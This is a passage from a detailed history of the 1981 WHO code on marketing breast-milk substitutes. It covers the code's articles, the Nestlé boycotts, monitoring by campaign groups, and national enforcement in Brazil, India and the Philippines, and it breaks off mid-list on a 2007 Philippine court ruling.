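A ban on advertising can also protect the market leader. Nestlé sold about half of the formula in developing countries, while the three American firms together had about 15%. A smaller firm needs advertising more than a firm whose brand mothers already know. This may partly explain why Nestlé announced that it welcomed the Code while its American competitors fought it, although Nestlé was also the company facing a boycott.

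### Products and information: Articles 1 to 4

The Code has eleven articles, and nearly all of its rules use the word "should". "Shall" appears only at the end of Article 11, where it applies to reporting and to the technical help WHO gives governments on request.

The Code's aim, stated in Article 1, is safe and adequate nutrition for infants, achieved by protecting breastfeeding and ensuring the proper use of substitutes "when these are necessary". Article 2 applies the rules to breast-milk substitutes, feeding bottles and teats.

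Neither Article 2 nor the definitions in Article 3 give the age at which a milk stops being a breast-milk substitute. Article 3 describes infant formula as a product that meets an infant's normal needs up to "between four and six months of age". Manufacturers later argued that the Code therefore covered only formula for babies under six months. UNICEF's 2023 guide, *What I Should Know About ‘the Code’*, rejects that argument but concedes that the original definition was "awkward" and ambiguous.

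The drafting history supports the manufacturers more than UNICEF acknowledges. Mork told the Assembly that any food given after the first four to six months no longer counted as a replacement for breast milk, unless a company marketed it as one. This original wording left firms room to develop and advertise milks for older babies, though WHO has since extended the rules to milks for children up to age three.

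Article 4 makes governments responsible for objective information on infant feeding. Leaflets, films and other materials for mothers should explain the benefits of breastfeeding, how introducing a bottle affects it, and the difficulty of reversing a decision not to breastfeed. If they discuss formula, they should also cover its cost and the health hazards of using it unnecessarily or improperly. Manufacturers may still donate educational materials if the government requests them and approves them in writing, or if the donation follows government guidelines. These materials may carry the company's name but not a product name. UNICEF describes this permission as a loophole, which WHO closed in later guidance.

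### Mothers, hospitals and health workers: Articles 5 to 7

Article 5 bans all advertising and other promotion to the general public. Companies should not give samples to pregnant women, mothers or their families, directly or through others, and marketing staff should not seek contact with pregnant women or mothers of young children. The rule on gifts is narrower, covering only gifts to pregnant women and mothers, and only articles that "may promote" the use of substitutes or bottle feeding. A company can therefore give something to a father or grandmother, or describe a present to the mother as a gesture of goodwill.

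Article 6 covers the hospitals and clinics that companies had found valuable. These facilities should not display formula or posters for it, or use mothercraft nurses provided or paid by a manufacturer. Only health workers, or community workers if necessary, should demonstrate how to prepare formula, and only to families who need it.

Paragraph 6.6 allows manufacturers to supply hospitals with formula free or at a low price. The Code distinguishes these "supplies", which are provided "for social purposes" and for use over an extended period, from the samples it bans, which are small quantities given away. A company may therefore donate a large stock of formula to a maternity ward, even though it may not give a mother there a single tin.

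The paragraph has two safeguards. Hospitals should use the donated formula only for infants who "have to be fed on breast-milk substitutes", and companies should not use donations as a sales inducement. But the text does not specify which infants these are. It also does not explain how to tell a charitable donation from an inducement, although bottle feeding on the ward could itself leave a mother dependent on formula. Paragraph 6.7 addresses part of this danger. If a hospital gives out donated formula for use at home, it should take steps to ensure that supplies continue for as long as the infant needs them. The donor only has to "bear in mind" this responsibility. Nestlé and its critics fought over the wording on supplies for years.

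Under Article 7, companies should give health workers only scientific and factual information, and should not offer them money or gifts to promote formula. Health workers should not accept such gifts or money, or pass samples on to mothers. Industry officials objected that this left doctors too little discretion, since even a physician could not give a patient a free tin of formula.

The article restricts sponsorship much less. A manufacturer can pay for a doctor's fellowship, study tour, research or conference attendance if both disclose the payment to the doctor's institution. Companies could therefore continue some of the practices that had won them influence over doctors.

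### Sales staff, labels and quality: Articles 8 to 10

Article 8 removes a financial incentive for individual salespeople to sell formula. Companies should not set sales quotas for formula or count formula sales when they calculate bonuses, though they can still pay bonuses on the overall sales of their other products. Marketing staff should not educate mothers about infant feeding as part of their job, which the milk nurses had done.

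Under Article 9, every container of infant formula should carry a clear and conspicuous message in an appropriate language. It has four parts:

- the words "Important Notice" or an equivalent
- a statement that breastfeeding is superior
- a statement that mothers should use the product only on a health worker's advice
- instructions for preparing the formula and a warning about the dangers of preparing it badly

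Labels should not have pictures of infants or anything else that idealizes formula, but they may have drawings that show how to prepare it. Sweetened condensed milk is unsuitable for infants, so its label should not explain how to turn it into infant formula. Article 10, on quality, refers to the Codex standards.

### Putting the Code into practice: Article 11

Governments should act on the Code, make their measures public and apply them equally to all manufacturers. They are also responsible for monitoring, individually and together through WHO. Manufacturers and campaign groups should help them.

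Under paragraph 11.3, manufacturers should do more than obey national law. "Independently of any other measures taken", they should monitor their own marketing and make sure that their conduct follows the Code "at every level". After the vote, according to EBSCO, the companies complained that the Code went too far but agreed to abide by it in countries that adopted it. Paragraph 11.3 makes no exception for countries without a law. A company could ignore the paragraph without legal risk, but it could not truthfully claim that the Code did not apply until a government legislated.

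Paragraph 11.4 gives campaign groups, professional bodies and concerned individuals the responsibility of telling manufacturers and the relevant government authority about conduct that breaches the Code. This gave groups such as IBFAN, formed in 1979, a recognized role in monitoring companies. An activist who complained to Nestlé about a poster in a clinic could now cite a text that 118 governments had approved. But the paragraph gives campaigners no powers. They cannot demand documents, and companies have no duty to answer them.

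Nobody has the task of enforcing the Code, and no international body hears complaints, rules on disputed wording or imposes penalties. Governments report to WHO each year, and the Director-General reports to the Assembly every other year. When campaigners and Nestlé later asked WHO to clarify the paragraph on hospital supplies, WHO at first replied that only governments could interpret a text they had adopted.

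IBFAN's overview of the rules, *International Code of Marketing of Breast-Milk Substitutes and Resolutions*, acknowledges that the Code is "weaker than the ideal" and that some definitions and articles are open to interpretation. The Assembly had asked the Director-General to propose revisions if the first report on implementation showed a need for them, but it left the 1981 text in place and closed gaps through later resolutions.

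### The other UN codes

The Code was one of about thirty international codes and guidelines for multinational companies proposed in the 1970s. Governments of developing countries wanted such codes because they could not supervise foreign companies as they could domestic ones. The foreign companies' head offices were abroad, and governments often lacked information about those companies' business elsewhere. Developing countries also regulated multinational companies themselves, and 22 of the 29 in a UN survey that Sikkink cites adopted rules between 1967 and 1980.

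The most ambitious proposal was a general UN code of conduct for all multinational companies, which a UN commission made one of its top priorities in 1976. In Richter's account, it failed under opposition led by the United States, the largest source of foreign investment, and the negotiators had more or less given up by the mid-1980s. In March 1991 the American government instructed its embassies to build a consensus "quietly" against further talks. The following year the president of the UN General Assembly reported that delegations wanted "a fresh approach" because they considered foreign investment important.

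Most of the other proposals failed as well. Between them, Sikkink and Richter name seven texts that UN bodies did adopt.

| Year | Text | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Declaration on multinational enterprises and social policy | International Labour Organization |
| 1979 | Code of ethics for international trade in food | Codex Alimentarius Commission |
| 1980 | Principles and rules on restrictive business practices | UN General Assembly |
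| 1981 | Code of marketing of breast-milk substitutes | World Health Assembly |
| 1985 | Code of conduct on the distribution and use of pesticides | UN Food and Agriculture Organization |
| 1985 | Guidelines for consumer protection | United Nations |
| 1988 | Ethical criteria for the promotion of medicinal drugs | WHO |

Richter believes that governments would have abandoned even the codes of the 1980s without constant pressure from international citizens' networks. Del Ponte notes that the formula code dealt with one industry and rested on one idea, the superiority of breast milk, so its drafters could be far more specific than those who drafted codes for all multinational companies. Opponents of the formula code based much of their case on that specificity.

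### Why this code passed

Sikkink attributes the agreement on formula to five favorable conditions. The first was consensual knowledge, political scientists' term for beliefs about cause and effect that the parties to a negotiation share, whether or not the beliefs are true. By 1980 even the manufacturers accepted that breastfeeding was best. There was also evidence of harm. In a 1979 study of low-income families in São Paulo, 32% of bottle-fed babies were malnourished, compared with 9% of breastfed babies. Nearly a quarter of the bottle-fed babies needed hospital treatment, and none of the breastfed babies did. The parties did not agree on the effect of advertising, which the American government disputed to the end.

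Campaign groups used this knowledge well. They collected and distributed scientific studies, and INFACT printed companies' statements next to the findings of researchers and health professionals. Their boycott also targeted a vulnerable company. Nestlé had nearly $2 billion in American sales by the mid-1970s and planned to double them by 1982, so American shoppers could threaten far more than its formula business.

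Only nineteen months passed between the Geneva meeting and the vote, compared with some sixteen years of discussion for the general UN code, so opponents had less time to organize. Sikkink's last condition is the favorable atmosphere of the host organization. Delegates to the World Health Assembly are mostly health ministers and their advisers, who had more reason than trade officials to treat formula as a health problem.

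Sikkink thought equally precise codes would be harder to achieve for medicines, because the same conditions did not yet exist there. Many patients need drugs, whereas most babies do not need formula, and the right use differs from one drug to the next. A company that sells mainly through doctors also has less to fear from a consumer boycott than one that sells chocolate and coffee. In 1981 the American government was already worried that the formula code would become a precedent for medicines.

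That worry had some basis, since WHO did adopt criteria for drug promotion in 1988. This does not refute Sikkink, whose prediction was about how precise such a code could be. We cannot tell from a single success which of her five conditions were necessary. American opposition was evidently not decisive on its own, since the formula code passed despite an American vote against it, while the general code failed after years of American resistance.

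## The Nestlé boycott and monitoring by campaign groups, 1981 to 1998

The Code made governments responsible for monitoring companies and called on manufacturers and campaign groups to help them. When the World Health Assembly commissioned the Code in *WHA Resolution 33.32* (1980), it also asked WHO's Director-General to evaluate the effect of member states' measures. WHO depended on governments for this information, and most had no rules of their own to check companies against. By the end of 1983 only 25 of WHO's 157 member states had a national code, according to McGraw Hill's *Nestle The Infant Formula Controversy*, a business school case study. The groups that had campaigned for the Code therefore did much of the monitoring.

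### How IBFAN recorded violations

Six campaign groups founded IBFAN at the end of the Geneva meeting in October 1979. *The Boycott Book*, a history by the campaign network World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action (WABA), names five: War on Want, the Third World Working Group, INFACT, the International Organization of Consumers Unions, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which put pressure on American companies through their shareholders. By 1983 IBFAN had 100 member organizations in 67 countries. Member groups ran its three central offices, in Geneva, Minneapolis and Penang, Malaysia. *Action for Corporate Accountability*, the Minnesota Historical Society's guide to the American campaign's archive, quotes IBFAN describing itself as a "facade of unity" and a "paper tiger".

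IBFAN had no right to inspect anything, but its members could visit local clinics and shops. The American archive holds the kinds of evidence campaigners collected: photographs, packaging, posters and advertisements, surveys of maternity wards, and interviews with hospital staff and parents. IBFAN also set up an International Code Documentation Centre, whose task, according to *The Code Handbook* (Sokol, 2005), was to track compliance by governments and companies.

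A practice counts as a violation only if it conflicts with one of the Code's articles, which is simple to judge in some cases. Article 9.2 calls for labels in a language appropriate to the country. According to *The issue*, IBFAN's overview of the campaign, IBFAN reported in 1994 that Nestlé and Wyeth had both violated this article in Malawi. In India, monitors found a poster in a hospital reception room advertising a milk called Amulspray as "An Excellent Substitute for Mother's Milk". Article 6 rules out such posters in health facilities.

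Other cases need more judgment. Multinational Monitor's *Babies At Risk* (1984), which reprinted examples from IBFAN, describes a company's booklet for mothers in Malaysia. The booklet had two pages on breastfeeding, with a gloomy drawing, and four on bottle feeding, with a cheerful photograph. Under the Code, materials for mothers should not idealize formula, but the Code does not define idealizing, so the monitor had to decide whether the booklet did this. IBFAN also criticized television advertisements for Nestlé's baby cereals, although the Code covers a cereal only if a company presents it as a replacement for breast milk.

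IBFAN published its findings in *Breaking the Rules*, a series of reports that describe violations company by company. Multinational Monitor (1992) reported that the 1991 edition listed hundreds of violations by more than 80 companies. For the 1998 edition, monitors in 39 countries interviewed mothers and health professionals and surveyed health facilities and shops between January and September 1997. They found that every major manufacturer was violating many of the Code's provisions.

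### Nestlé's instructions and the Muskie commission

The boycott that INFACT had begun in 1977 was still running when the Assembly adopted the Code. In February 1982 Nestlé sent its marketing staff instructions on how to apply the Code in developing countries. At that year's Assembly, A. Tarutia of Papua New Guinea called the instructions a "serious distortion" of the Code and complained that they encouraged practices it prohibited. According to Richter, the instructions allowed Nestlé to keep giving free formula to health workers and institutions. Nestlé could cite paragraph 6.6 to defend donations to institutions, but it had a weaker case for giving formula to health workers, who under Article 7 should receive samples only for professional evaluation or research.

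In May 1982 Nestlé created the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission and appointed Edmund Muskie, a former US senator and secretary of state, to chair it. The commission reviewed the company's instructions, investigated complaints from INFACT and other boycott groups, and recommended action. The archive guide calls it "purportedly independent", since Nestlé had set it up. Its record seems mixed. WABA, which had no reason to favour the commission, says that it accepted some lax readings of the Code but also pressed Nestlé to revise its instructions. The commission could not compel Nestlé to act, but it gave campaigners a body that would investigate complaints against the company, which the Code itself did not provide.

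Nestlé also set up an office in Washington to fight the boycott, with an annual budget that WABA estimates at more than $20 million. The office's president, Rafael Pagan, believed the boycott depended on support from American churches. He proposed to "strip the activists of the moral authority" that this support gave them. Nestlé refused to meet the boycott's leaders and dealt directly with the heads of religious organizations. To satisfy the religious leaders, it adopted more and more of the Code as company policy. In October 1983 Nestlé announced it had beaten the boycott.

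### Pressure and the agreement of January 1984

INFACT's leaders did not expect to win until they estimated that the disputed practices earned Nestlé about $40 million a year. Douglas Johnson, who led the campaign, explained that the boycott only had to cost Nestlé more than the practices were worth, not defeat the whole company. Those costs could come from lost sales, extra advertising, the expense of fighting back, or damage to the company's image and plans.

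Lost sales alone could hardly have cost Nestlé $40 million. At a profit margin of 10%, for example, the company would have had to lose $400 million in sales to lose that much profit, or about a fifth of its American sales in the mid-1970s. Other costs therefore mattered a great deal, and WABA estimated that the Washington office alone accounted for half of the $40 million.

In late October 1983 INFACT started a new drive against Taster's Choice, Nestlé's instant coffee. In Boston it recruited 450 volunteers in 30 days and collected 60,000 signatures in three months, and campaigners pressed supermarket managers to take the coffee off their shelves. In December Nestlé opened negotiations with the International Nestlé Boycott Committee, which represented the groups taking part, and UNICEF joined the talks to explain disputed passages of the Code. The committee had reduced its demands to four:

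- warnings about health hazards on the labels of all breast-milk substitutes
- all the information the Code requires in literature for doctors and mothers
- an end to personal gifts to health workers
- free supplies only for infants with a medical need for them

Nestlé agreed to change its policy in all four areas. On 25 January 1984 Carl Angst, a Nestlé executive vice president, and William Thompson, a Presbyterian church official who represented the committee, signed a joint agreement. It covered Nestlé's marketing outside Western Europe. European groups, which wanted the Code applied everywhere, opposed the settlement. But an international conference in Mexico recommended suspending the boycott for six months while monitors checked whether Nestlé kept to the agreement.

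Nestlé proclaimed victory in October and was negotiating by December, which suggests that the boycott worked. But the company had already made most of its concessions to church leaders, who were asking how it would apply the Code. Without the Code, the church leaders would have had no agreed standard to hold Nestlé to. Johnson himself thought pressure in the American market and campaigns in poor countries had worked together, and that only Nestlé could say which had mattered more.

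### The field survey of 1984

INFACT gathered field data from thirteen countries for a July–August 1984 monitoring report cited by Sikkink. IBFAN's *Breaking the Rules in 1984* gives fourteen countries, and WABA mentions a ten-country survey. These publications probably drew on overlapping fieldwork.

IBFAN counted more than 400 violations. Abbott, American Home Products, Bristol-Myers, Nestlé and the dairy firm Cooperative Condens Fabrick committed 75% of them. The largest category was samples and supplies, with 159 violations, followed by labels with 103 and literature for mothers with 36.

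In Santo Domingo, Dominican Republic, Abbott gave one clinic 120 ready-to-feed bottles a week. The clinic delivered 50 to 70 babies a month, so it received seven to ten bottles per newborn, and staff fed formula to all of them. In the Philippines, Bristol-Myers had donated a hospital nursery's cribs and equipment and paid for 43 staff uniforms. The hospital's policy prescribed bottle feeding with the company's Enfamil, and almost no one there breastfed.

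Nestlé had improved, but monitors still found samples, gifts to health workers and literature that broke the Code. A Nestlé representative in the Philippines gave free samples to pediatricians and then copied a record of which milk each doctor prescribed.

The survey also showed what can happen when only one company changes its conduct. In March 1984, two months after Nestlé agreed to stop giving Peruvian hospitals large quantities of free formula, Wyeth started giving it to them for the first time. Nestlé accepted that hospitals should stop sending mothers home with packs of formula, but said it had not gone further because no single company could end the practice alone.

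On 4 October 1984 the boycott committee recommended ending the boycott. It judged that Nestlé was not yet complying fully but was acting in good faith and dealing adequately with labels, literature and gifts. The question of supplies remained unsettled because nobody had defined which infants "have to be fed" on breast-milk substitutes. European campaigners had also failed to get Nestlé to commit to applying the Code in their countries without waiting for governments.

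### Free supplies and the second boycott

The dispute over supplies went back to paragraph 6.6, which allowed donations to "institutions or organizations". Halfdan Mahler, WHO's Director-General when the Assembly adopted the Code, maintained that these words meant orphanages and similar welfare agencies, not hospitals. That may well have been the intention, but the paragraph is in the article on health care, so companies could reasonably read it as permission to supply maternity wards.

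WHO had at first declined to interpret the paragraph. As part of the 1984 settlement, it agreed to a plan by David Tejada, an assistant director-general, under which WHO and UNICEF would advise governments and each government would define for itself which infants needed formula. In December 1985 the two agencies convened experts, who went further and concluded that hospitals needed very little formula, should buy it through normal channels and should not receive free or subsidized supplies.

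They reasoned that a hospital that received enough formula for every baby was getting far more than it needed, whatever the donor's motive. Most babies born in hospital are full-term and need only colostrum, the mother's first milk, for 24 to 48 hours, which is often as long as they stay. Only a few need a substitute in that time.

In May 1986 the World Health Assembly adopted this position. It urged member states to ensure that maternity wards bought the small amounts of formula they needed in the ordinary way, instead of accepting free or subsidized supplies. This made the definition of need much less important, because a hospital would have to pay even for the formula that some babies needed. But the Assembly addressed governments, not companies, limited the rule to maternity wards, and left paragraph 6.6 in the Code.

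INFACT had turned to a campaign against General Electric over nuclear weapons. Its infant formula staff left in January 1986 and formed Action for Corporate Accountability, which kept monitoring the companies. In May 1988 IBFAN and the consumers' organization published a survey that placed Nestlé and Wyeth among the six worst violators of the Code, according to Isis International's *Nestle's boycott*. On 28 June Action for Corporate Accountability told Nestlé and Wyeth's owner, American Home Products, to end free supplies or face a boycott.

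It began the second boycott on 4 October 1988, according to WABA. Richter and the Minnesota archive guide put the start in 1989, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) put it in 1990. But in *Group Urges Renewal of Nestle Boycott*, a Los Angeles Times report from the day of the announcement, the group's director says that almost two and a half years had passed since the 1986 resolution, which fits October 1988. The later dates may come from campaigns elsewhere, since groups in Britain, Ireland, Sweden and several other countries had joined by 1989.

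Multinational Monitor (1988) reported that Johnson, now the national chair of Action for Corporate Accountability, accused Nestlé of breaking its 1984 promises. Both companies rejected the charges and said they were complying with WHO's rules and national codes. The Code still allowed donations, so the companies could cite it in their defence, but campaigners could point to the Assembly's later statement that maternity wards should not receive them.

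In 1989 the new International Association of Infant Food Manufacturers proposed a two-day meeting with WHO and UNICEF to settle the matter. Most of the groups it invited refused, and asked why the industry had not wanted a meeting in 1986. Five child health specialists, including Derrick Jelliffe and Michael Latham, also advised WHO and UNICEF against more consultation. They wrote in an open letter that free formula in maternity wards was purely promotional and served no charitable purpose.

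The Assembly returned to the subject three times. In 1990 it noted that free and cheap supplies of formula were still reaching hospitals and harming breastfeeding. In 1992 it urged governments to end these supplies through measures "appropriate to national circumstances". That year the manufacturers' association agreed to stop providing them to hospitals by December, but only in developing countries. Some manufacturers were unwilling to stop in rich countries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UNICEF and WHO Promote Breast-Feeding Campaign*.

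In May 1994 the Assembly urged governments to ensure there were no free or subsidized supplies "in any part of the health care system". The new wording removed the distinction between maternity wards and other clinics, and covered every product under the Code, including bottles and teats. Donations remained possible in emergency relief, under much the same safeguards the Code had set for hospitals in 1981.

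The loophole took thirteen years to close, and even then governments still had to turn the Assembly's request into rules that hospitals and companies would follow. The evidence on what companies did is mixed. In 1991 hospital staff told the Los Angeles Times that Nestlé's representatives were visiting less often and had stopped handing out free formula. But monitoring for *Breaking the Rules* in 1998 found companies making private agreements to give health facilities free formula when the facilities needed it. In Pakistan the local IBFAN group found free supplies widely available the same year, and a former company representative described doctors as "purchased by companies".

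The second boycott had some effect on sales, at least in Britain. The Church of England's General Synod endorsed a boycott of Nescafé in July 1991. Over the next year, British sales of the coffee fell by 3%, a drop worth between £5.5 million and £8 million, even though Nestlé spent 27% more on advertising it. The main competitor's sales rose slightly, although it cut its advertising by more than 40%. These figures come from WABA, and one year's sales of one brand cannot rule out other causes. Even if the boycott caused the whole fall, Nestlé did not keep its 1984 promise to end the disputed practices.

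### Monitoring free of commercial influence

The Assembly also changed its position on who should monitor the Code. In 1986 it had urged governments to make "the fullest use" of all parties, including manufacturers, in monitoring. Richter reports that companies then lobbied hard for seats on national monitoring committees in Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Swaziland and Zimbabwe.

In May 1996 the Assembly urged governments to ensure that monitoring was transparent, independent and "free from commercial influence". A committee with a formula company on it would not meet this standard, and neither would a body like the Muskie commission, which Nestlé had created to investigate its own conduct. Companies could still check their own conduct, as the Code asks them to, but governments could no longer treat that as independent monitoring.

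The resolution covers only commercial interests. IBFAN takes no side in the formula market, but its members were boycotting Nestlé while they monitored the company. When *Breaking the Rules* came out in 1998, Nestlé's Brazilian branch offered to sponsor it, while companies in Europe attacked it in letters and press releases.

### Selective evidence and the first random survey

Critics can object that the campaigners' monitors went looking for violations and published what they found. Johnson acknowledged that INFACT monitored Nestlé both to measure progress and to gain "ammunition" for its public campaign. A count of violations, such as the 400 in 1984, also does not show how many clinics the monitors visited without finding any, and more monitors would have produced a higher total.

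The rankings have a similar weakness. IBFAN repeatedly named Nestlé as the worst offender, but Nestlé was also the largest seller. A company with more products in more countries will commit more violations even if it behaves no worse than its rivals.

The individual reports seem more reliable than the totals. IBFAN's 1994 edition covered 74 manufacturers in 62 countries, and Nestlé sent a detailed reply. According to WABA, the company admitted but defended the practices described in 91 cases involving baby milk and 64 involving other baby food. It said, for example, that providing Philippine health workers with a car and driver was a normal courtesy. In these cases the two sides agreed that the conduct had happened but disagreed about whether it was acceptable. The campaigners had also shown in 1984 that they could report an improvement and end a boycott because of it.

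Researchers have since found violations in many more places. Becker, Zambrano and colleagues (2022), in *Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code of Marketing*, examined 657 items produced since 1981 and kept 153 studies, from at least 95 countries. With so many studies, it is unlikely that IBFAN was describing a few isolated incidents. Finding out how common violations were, however, required questioning people chosen without regard to whether they had anything to report.

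The Interagency Group on Breastfeeding Monitoring, a coalition of 27 British church, academic and development organizations, commissioned the first survey to monitor compliance with the Code by random sampling. It issued the results as *Cracking the Code*, and the British Medical Journal published them in 1998. The researchers worked in Dhaka in Bangladesh, Warsaw in Poland, Durban in South Africa and Bangkok in Thailand. The four countries differed in wealth, location and how far they had put the Code into effect. In these cities, the researchers interviewed more than 3,400 women and health workers and checked health facilities for free samples and company literature.

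In Bangkok, 97 of 370 mothers (26%) had received free samples, compared with only 1 of 385 in Dhaka. In the worst of the four cities, half of the health facilities had received free samples that they were not using for research or professional evaluation, the two purposes the Code allows. Up to one in five health workers had accepted gifts from companies. The Independent reported that 56% of facilities in Warsaw had received information from companies that was meant for health workers and broke the Code.

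These figures support IBFAN's claim that violations were common. They also show how much violations varied from place to place, which IBFAN's reports could not. Bangladesh was the only one of the four countries with a law on marketing formula, which may explain the result in Dhaka. But companies also had less reason to give samples to mothers who were too poor to become customers. Four cities are too few to separate the two explanations.

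*Cracking the Code* also reported that mothers who had received company-branded information that was negative about breastfeeding were more likely to bottle-feed. The information may have influenced them, or mothers who had already chosen the bottle may have been more likely to pick up company leaflets or remember them.

On the day the coalition launched the report, a Nestlé spokesperson dismissed it on BBC radio as criticism from "self-appointed groups". According to WABA, the spokesperson had not yet seen a copy. Nestlé told the *Church Times* that research did not change its position and that it stood by its promise to the Synod to follow the Code. A week later the company said it took the report seriously. None of these statements addressed the sampling or the numbers.

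## National laws and the resistance to them, 1981 to 2018

A law like Bangladesh's was the obvious way to make companies follow the Code. But governments that tried to pass one met organized opposition, and some that succeeded did little to enforce their laws.

### What an enforceable law needs

To enforce the Code, a government needs a statute or a decree with the force of law, an authority responsible for it, inspectors who look for violations, and penalties for companies that commit them. Sokol's handbook, which offers governments a model law, covers administration and monitoring as well as the marketing rules.

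Under a voluntary code, officials can ask a company to stop a practice but cannot force it to. The Philippines tried a voluntary code first, in 1981. Between 1984 and 1986, more than half of the clinics in a study in Metropolitan Cebu were still handing out formula samples, and 40% let sales representatives meet mothers. The government then passed a law. Over the next two years, both practices declined sharply and stopped in many clinics, according to *Breastfeeding, first-food systems and corporate power*, a case study of the Philippines (Baker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2021). The government had also been running media campaigns for breastfeeding since 1984, but the legal ban better explains the sudden fall in free samples.

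A law without inspectors depends on companies and shops obeying it voluntarily. *Point‐of‐sale promotion of breastmilk substitutes and commercially produced complementary foods* found formula promotions in shops in Phnom Penh, the Kathmandu Valley and Dar es Salaam, although Cambodia, Nepal and Tanzania all restricted them by law. *Pilot implementation of a monitoring and enforcement system for the International Code* (Hou, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes how Cambodia later tried to improve enforcement. The government formed an oversight board from several ministries and wrote detailed guidance for its decree. In 2017 it ran a seven-month pilot in four urban areas. It trained 85 monitors, who checked shops and health facilities, and it took action against violators.

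A 2003 survey in the British Medical Journal compared Burkina Faso, which had a law, with Togo, which had none. The researchers covered 43 health facilities and 66 shops and distribution points in 16 cities, and interviewed 186 health providers as well as mothers of infants. The Irish Times' *Baby milk marketing breaks rules* reported that manufacturers were violating the Code at similar levels in both countries. *Monitoring the international code in west Africa*, a notice in the aid workers' journal Field Exchange, concluded that legislation alone does not ensure compliance and pointed to the shortage of monitoring.

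A single survey of two countries cannot prove that Burkina Faso's law had no effect, because violations there might have been worse without it. But if officials had been enforcing the law, it should have made some visible difference. The survey fits better with the Cebu study than it first appears to, because in both Burkina Faso and the Philippines the text of the law mattered less than whether clinics and companies had reason to obey it.

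### Brazil

Brazil put the Code into national law in 1988 and tightened its rules in 1992, 2001 and 2002. *Breastfeeding, first-food systems and corporate power* (Pachón Robles, Mialon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the revisions extended the rules to pacifiers, commercial baby foods and toddler milks. Anvisa, the federal health surveillance agency, oversees compliance through a network of local units. IBFAN's Brazilian organization, founded in 1983, had 72 member branches by 2004. It trains health inspectors and others to look for violations and publishes what they find.

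The median duration of breastfeeding in Brazil rose from 2.5 months in the mid-1970s to 9.9 months by 1999 and 14 months by 2007. The law cannot have started this recovery, because the median had already reached 6.8 months by 1986. Brazil also adopted a national breastfeeding program in 1981 and began building a network of milk banks in 1985, and its 1988 constitution gave women 120 days of maternity leave. The law probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the later increase it caused.

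Brazil's law has, on paper, everything it needs to be enforceable, but people whom Pachón Robles and colleagues interviewed thought that the sanctions were weak and that Anvisa did not respond when campaigners reported violations. One described the agency as "very permeated by the industry" and had seen a representative of the formula company Mead Johnson walk in without showing identification, while campaigners had to identify themselves.

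The evidence for these complaints is thin. The researchers interviewed only ten people, none of them from a formula company, and had no record of what lobbyists and officials discussed. They showed that the companies had access to Anvisa, but not that the access changed any decision. Still, formula sales in Brazil grew by about 750% between 2006 and 2020, under one of the strictest laws in the world, and the share of infants who were exclusively breastfed levelled off at about 37%.

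### India

India's *Infant Milk Substitutes, Feeding Bottles and Infant Foods Act* (1992) made violations a criminal offence with prison terms of up to three years. It also lets courts hear complaints from voluntary organizations that the government has named in its official gazette. These organizations could take a company to court even if no official wanted to act, whereas under the Code campaigners could only report a violation to the company or the authorities.

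The government named the Breastfeeding Promotion Network of India (BPNI) in 1995, according to *Stringent Legal Reform in Food Policy* (2024), a statement by BPNI and NAPi, another nutrition group. The Association for Consumers Action on Safety and Health had already filed a complaint against Nestlé India in November 1994 over the labelling of its products, including Lactogen formula and Cerelac cereal.

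Richter reports that two other companies named by consumer groups apologized for their violations. Nestlé instead asked the Delhi High Court in 1995 to declare parts of the Act unconstitutional, and argued that the Act was inconsistent with India's food laws. Its lawyers later narrowed the case to a request that manufacturers be free to follow either set of labelling provisions without risking prosecution. That was a more reasonable complaint, since the Act left an older food adulteration law in force and labels had to satisfy both.

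*Nestlé in the dock for 17-year-old complaint* (FoodNavigator-Asia, 2012) reports that a trial court in Delhi charged Nestlé India in 2012, more than seventeen years after the complaint. The company denied the charge. The right to bring a case evidently allowed a small consumer group to pursue a multinational company, but a penalty that might come decades later is a weak deterrent.

The Act also forbids companies to promote to the public manufactured foods for children under two, or to give health workers any financial benefit. In 2018 BPNI complained that companies were still trying to influence pediatricians and asked the health ministry to enforce the law. Nestlé defended its contacts with doctors as "science-sharing", according to NutraIngredients' *India infant formula row* (2018). *Law matters*, a study of eight South Asian countries, found that effective monitoring and enforcement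 were missing even where WHO had given the law its highest grade, "substantially aligned", which means that the law contains a large share of the Code's provisions. India's criminal penalties are also in doubt. In November 2025 BPNI (2025) wrote to ask the responsible minister to save the Act from decriminalization.

### The Philippines

President Corazon Aquino issued the Philippine law, known as the Milk Code, in October 1986, under powers that let her legislate by executive order. A committee drawn from four government departments approves or rejects advertisements for formula, and the Department of Health enforces the law. In 2004 the department began drafting stricter rules under the Milk Code because it thought companies were exploiting gaps in the existing ones. It revised the draft 19 times, accepted several of the industry's requests, and issued the rules in May 2006.

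The main opponent was the Pharmaceutical and Healthcare Association of the Philippines, whose members included the American formula makers Abbott, Mead Johnson and Wyeth. In January 2006 its chief executive warned President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo that the rules could bring sanctions from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Later that month the association's president told the chairman of a congressional trade committee that two members were reconsidering plans to expand their factories. Officials from the American embassy also pressed the health secretary. The government was divided. The Department of Trade and Industry sided with the companies, citing jobs and consumers' right to information.

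Nestlé, which was not a member of the association, distanced itself from it. The company accepted rules on products for babies up to twelve months old but not on milks for older children, and it opposed a ban on company funding for health workers' training and research.

The association petitioned the Supreme Court on 28 June 2006, and the judges at first refused to suspend the rules. On 1 August the president of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote to Arroyo that the rules would damage investors' confidence in the country. On 15 August the court reversed itself and suspended the rules. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ 2007) reported that observers had noticed the timing. The timing is weak evidence that the Chamber influenced the judges, because the letter went to Arroyo and the association had already asked the court in July to reconsider its refusal.

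The suspension lasted almost fourteen months. Baker and colleagues calculate that it put 10,746 infants at risk of dying, or 27 a day. This is far too high as an estimate of the deaths the delay caused. By their own figures, near-universal breastfeeding would save about 9,000 Filipino children a year, or 25 a day, so the calculation assumes the new rules would have persuaded almost every mother to breastfeed at once.

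The court ruled on 9 October 2007, in *Pharmaceutical and Health Care Association of the Philippines v. Duque* (2007). It first rejected the Department of Health's claim that it could apply the World Health Assembly's resolutions directly. An international rule can become Philippine law through legislation, or automatically if it is customary law. The Senate had not approved the resolutions as a treaty, and the department offered no evidence that states felt bound by them, as customary law requires. The Code of 1981 had legal force in the Philippines only because the Milk Code had copied most of it into a statute. The court thus rejected, for the Philippines, the route to binding force that Del Ponte had hoped for in 1982.

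The department could therefore enforce only what the Milk Code itself allowed. By that test, two parts of the 2006 rules failed:

- The total ban on advertising was void, because the Milk Code lets companies advertise with the committee's approval.
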